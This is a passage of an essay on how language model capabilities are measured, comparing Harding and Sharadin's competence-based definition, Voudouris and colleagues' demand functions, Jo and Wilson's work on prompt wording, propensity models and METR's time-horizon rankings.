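Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs. She may understand this but fail because she doesn't follow the question. Similarly, a language model that can't reply in the required format may still assign a high probability to the right answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists other reasons a model might do worse than its competence allows, such as extra demands that come with the task.

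The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) build this distinction into a definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the wording of the prompt as a background condition. A query is what a prompt is about, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34, and many different prompts can contain the same query. Their human example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability.

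Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success under some background conditions is not enough to show that a model can do a task, because the success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from others, but much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

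They therefore count only the queries where a model "tries" to do the task. The model can do the task if it reliably succeeds on those queries under at least some background conditions. They put "tries" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. A reply counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the reply is that it is directed at that task.

### What it is for a model to try

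Harding and Sharadin suggest testing addition by checking how a model's answer responds to changes in the prompt. The answer should change when we change the numbers but stay the same when we change only the phrasing, say from "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 fails this test because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24.

A model that misreads an instruction can therefore count as not having tried the intended task. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" but 2334 to "What do 23 and 34 make together?" If changing 23 to 24 changes the second answer to 2434, the best explanation is that the model is joining the digits, so it has succeeded at a different task rather than failed at addition. When replies alone don't show what a model is doing, researchers may have to examine its internal processing.

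This can remove a reversal. Suppose the terse/detailed example has 100 questions, and A fails 50 of them on detailed prompts. In 45 of those failures, A misread the instructions and summarised the question. All other replies from both models are real attempts.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Terse prompts, all replies | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Detailed prompts, all replies | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
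| Detailed prompts, attempts only | 50 of 55 (91%) | 80 of 100 |

If we count only the questions each model attempted, A leads with both kinds of prompt. But if A had answered all 100 questions and got 50 wrong, the reversal would remain. So whether a reversal reflects a change in capability depends on how the model failed, such as by answering wrongly or by not answering, and a table of scores doesn't show this.

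Dropping the other 45 replies could also make the comparison unfair, because the 55 questions that A attempted may have been the easier ones. Scoring B on the same 55 would fix this. Harding and Sharadin themselves warn against making claims about a model's ability when it tries on only a narrow range of queries.

### Does "reliably" bring back a proportion?

"Reliably" in the definition refers to a proportion of queries. For background conditions, the definition requires only that suitable ones exist. By this definition, a model that adds correctly with only one wording in a thousand can add, as long as it gets most sums right with that wording.

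This is a much weaker requirement than the proportional analysis sets for fragility. "Can add" is like "breakable", which applies even to the concrete block with one weak spot. That may be the right meaning of "can", since someone who fears that a model could help write malware has good reason to worry about a single prompt that works. But the existence of a good prompt doesn't come in degrees, so it can't show which of two models is more capable.

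To compare models, Harding and Sharadin propose testing each one under the conditions that suit it best. They argue that giving every model the same conditions confuses performance with competence, because a condition may hinder one model more than another. They allow only conditions in which the model tries to do the task, which rules out a prompt that contains the answer. The resulting best-prompt ranking puts A ahead of B by 90% to 80%. It also puts Flan-T5-XL ahead of Flan-T5-large by 81% to 54%, if "lacks" and "excludes" are the only wordings and all the replies are attempts. Flan-T5-XL's 19% with "excludes" would not count against it.

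However, the test for trying still has to depend on a proportion of wordings. Taken literally, it disqualifies any answer that changes with the wording. The model that joined the digits would fail on both its answers, since a rewording also turns its correct answer of 57 into 2334. A single misunderstood phrase would then show that the model never tries to add, which can't be right.

Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to check whether a model is trying, and they limit it to changes that the model could encounter in use. A natural fix is to require that an answer persist across most of those rewordings. But then someone has to decide which rewordings count and how many are enough, the same questions that the phrase "a suitable proportion" raised about fragility.

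### Tea at 62.5%

Voudouris and colleagues have a different objection to averages. They also treat capabilities as dispositions, but they hold that we can't measure a disposition without a hypothesis about what causes it to show itself.

Voudouris and colleagues imagine people who want to know the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of how heat affects materials. These people dip in whatever is at hand, including tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They record whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether anyone flinches. Five of the eight results are positive, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Voudouris and colleagues think that a score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, is no better as a measurement of mathematical capability.

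The tea's score tends to rise with heat, but it also depends on the collection of objects. If we add three tubes whose liquid passes the mark in any warm drink, the same tea scores 8 out of 11, or 73%. Once a tea is hot enough to set off every object, a hotter tea gets the same score.

This is a strong argument against treating an average as an amount of capability, but a weaker one against using averages to rank. If all the objects respond only to heat, the hotter of two teas will set off at least as many of them as the cooler one, whichever objects we choose. The ranking can be wrong only if some objects respond to something else, such as a person who flinches at the smell. Likewise, if two models really do swap ranks between two prompts, success must depend on more than one property of the models.

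Voudouris and colleagues want to replace the average with a function from a task's demands to the probability of success. For arithmetic, the tester might guess that sums get harder with more steps, longer numbers and more carrying. The tester measures these features from the sums themselves, before any model has tried them, then varies the features while keeping the model fixed. Voudouris and colleagues write the function as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a correct answer v given the features π of the task and its context and the properties θ of the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* applies a similar idea, using levels of demand that don't depend on which other models have taken the test.

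### Is wording a confound or part of the capability?

Voudouris and colleagues count sensitivity to phrasing and response format as confounds, factors that raise or lower a score without reflecting the capability. On the proportional analysis, prompts with "lacks" and prompts with "excludes" are different C-cases, and a model that fails on one of them is to that extent less disposed to succeed at the task.

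The two sides can therefore agree on every success rate and still disagree about what a reversal shows. In the case of the two Flan-T5 models, if wording is a confound, the capability is finding a word without a given letter. Its demands might include how common the letter is, but not which of two near-synonyms the tester used. The change of word has then disturbed the measurement, and the change of order doesn't show that either model is better at the task. On the proportional analysis, the change of word hasn't disturbed the measurement. Each model is better in some cases, and the overall order depends on how much weight those cases get.

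Ordinary judgements about people favour the confound view. An accountant who speaks only French can't help a client who explains a tax problem in English, but nobody would conclude that she is bad at accounting. Distinguishing a misunderstood prompt from a missing skill also helps with fixing failures. If a model fails a spelling question because it misunderstands "lacks", training it on spelling won't help.

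A defender of this view might say that an unlucky wording can keep a capable model from succeeding, as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking. But few prompts have eccentric wordings, just as few falls involve packing, so these prompts barely affect a model's average success. The two views seriously disagree only about common wordings, such as those that use the word "lacks".

The best reply in defense of averages is that nobody can give a language model a task without wording it somehow, and most users don't know which words suit which model. If a model fails on ordinary wording, its users don't get what they asked for, even if it could have succeeded with another prompt. Understanding requests, unlike the accountant's English, is also a large part of what people want from the system they are using. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly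 defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions, which can differ in, among other things, their limits on the form of the output.

Harding and Sharadin answer a related argument from the developers of HELM, who gave all models the same prompts and described prompts as user behaviour. They distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. The distinction is sound, but failures on ordinary wording matter just as much, because a buyer mostly wants to know what people can do with the model. Harding and Sharadin also recognise abilities specific to a deployment, for which the tester considers only the conditions that can occur there.

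Voudouris and colleagues don't apply their own criterion consistently here. They say that a disposition is relative to whichever features of the context cause the behaviour, and they mention a prompt's ambiguity as a feature that might define its own kind of disposition. Mizrahi and colleagues showed directly that wording can cause success or failure by changing only one word of a prompt.

The most defensible version of the confound view is probably that wording is a confound when a tester is measuring spelling, but part of the task when the tester is measuring how well a model carries out requests. The two sides then disagree about what the task includes, and no further test of the two Flan-T5 models would settle that. A tester can avoid the dispute by stating in advance whether the test measures the narrower or the broader capability.

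### What would the score be without the wording?

Correcting for a confound requires some idea of what the result would be without it. If sunlight is warming a thermometer, we can move the thermometer into the shade. But every prompt has some wording, so we can't observe how a model performs without the effects of wording. We could use each model's best wording, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, or try to average those effects out.

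Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, develop the second option. They argue that a score is evidence of capability only if the tester has a theory of what capability is, and that most testers leave theirs unstated. In the simplest theory they consider, a model's observed success on question i is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is its capability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the systematic effect of the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. Results from a single wording can't separate θᵢ from s(xᵢ). Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing the question.

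This assumption in effect defines capability as average success over natural wordings. Suppose that 80% of natural prompts in the terse/detailed example are terse. A's capability is then 82%, and terse wording adds 8 points while detailed wording subtracts 32. These effects average to zero because 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32. A leads here, as it did at the help desk, but B would lead if only half of natural prompts were terse. Capability defined this way is still a weighted average over prompts, so the order of the models still depends on which prompts count as natural. Jo and Wilson say that the true distribution of phrasings is unknowable and that any method of generating rewordings is a choice by the tester.

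In their experiment, a model's score with a benchmark's original wording differed from its average over 20 rewordings by up to 15 points in either direction. They tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, on eight tasks from LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. The rewordings of each question came from Mizrahi and colleagues' collection, and the experiment also varied the order of any answer options. On the rhyming task, Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B scored above their averages with the original wording, but Llama 3B scored below its average.

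On questions about how a typical person would judge causes, a smaller Qwen model beat Qwen 7B with the original wording, and Gemma 1B beat Gemma 4B. When Jo and Wilson averaged over rewordings, the larger model led in both pairs, which is the order they say they would expect. However, this task has only 146 questions, and they don't test whether the leads before and after averaging both exceed chance.

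Their figures for single questions overstate the effect of wording. On average, a model's result with one wording was 10 to 50 points away from its mean for that question. The models seem to have answered each rewording once, at a temperature that makes answers vary, so a question that a model gets right half the time at random would show a difference of 50 points even if wording had no effect. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with five rewordings per question, the gap between the original wording and the average was at most about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA.

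Jo and Wilson also analysed the seven models' answers under four theories of capability. One uses average accuracy, one uses item response theory, and two divide performance into skills. Rankings by accuracy and by item response theory were mostly the same. The choice of theory made more difference to what the scores meant. For example, both skill theories estimate social reasoning partly from the film recommendations. The estimates were markedly higher under the theory that also counts world knowledge as a skill, because a lack of knowledge could then account for some of the mistakes. This supports their claim that a score needs a theory, but in this experiment wording affected the order of the models more clearly than theory did.

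### When a prompt changes a model's inclinations

A prompt's wording might also affect what a model is inclined to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a capability as a latent, monotonic property. It is latent because testers have to infer it from results, and monotonic because having more of it never makes success less likely. A propensity, such as caution, differs because a model can have too much or too little of it. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a very cautious agent and a very reckless one both miss the best choice.

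The formula for success multiplies two S-shaped curves. One rises as the propensity passes a lower limit, and the other falls as it passes an upper limit. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the usual one for a capability.

Two models could therefore swap ranks without any change in capability if one wording made the better model too cautious to answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show that prompts can have this kind of effect. They gave 12 models instructions that pushed them, at seven strengths, towards one end or the other of four propensities. In 37 of the 48 model-propensity pairs, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level.

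But those instructions told the models openly how to behave, while "lacks" and "excludes" differ much less, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary rewording shifts a propensity. Anyone who explains a reversal this way should first measure the propensity on other questions, because otherwise the same explanation would fit any failure. Propensities also seem to explain little of what capabilities leave out. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added ratings of how much each question depended on propensities, their predictions of a model's successes on unfamiliar benchmarks improved by only 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

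### Long sums and large numbers

Voudouris and colleagues hold that we can meaningfully compare two systems' capabilities even if they have never faced the same contexts. Once every effect of wording and inclination is removed, this is plausible when tasks differ in only one way and the models' success curves don't cross. If one model's success rate falls to 50% at sums of 12 steps and another's at 30 steps, the second is better at long sums, even if the two tests had no sum in common.

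It is less clear what to say when sums can be hard in two ways. These two models are invented:

| Sum | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers of 2 digits | 98% | 98% |
| 20 numbers of 2 digits | 90% | 50% |
| 3 numbers of 10 digits | 60% | 90% |

P is better at long sums and Q is better at large numbers. The prompts all have the same wording, and we can measure the length of a sum and the size of its numbers without testing any model. Yet P has the higher average only if the prompts include more than three long sums for every four sums with large numbers. A shop that adds up long receipts should prefer P, and a bank that adds a few very large amounts should prefer Q.

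Voudouris and colleagues suggest summarising a capability by a measure such as the largest number of steps at which success stays high. P does better on that measure, but Q does better on the same measure for digits. They also allow testers to compare the whole surfaces or to give each model a separate capability for each demand. Either approach would describe P and Q well, but neither would show which model is more capable at arithmetic as a whole, because each model's surface is higher than the other's in some places.

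Curves can cross even when there is only one demand. The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model has a curve of success against task length, and its 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In late 2025, METR published these estimates for two models that newer ones have since overtaken:

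| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude is well ahead at the 50% success level and slightly behind at 80%, because its success rate declines more slowly as tasks get longer. If both curves are logistic in the logarithm of task length, they cross at about 46 minutes, where each model succeeds about 74% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does better on tasks shorter than that, and Claude does better on longer ones.

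The crossing itself may be due to chance. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude's 50% horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

METR already removes some of what Voudouris and colleagues would call confounds. Before the main test, its staff use a separate set of tasks to choose supporting software for each model and fix spurious failures. Success still depends on much besides task length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the two curves really cross, someone with ten-minute tasks and someone with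 four-hour tasks should still rank the two models in opposite orders.
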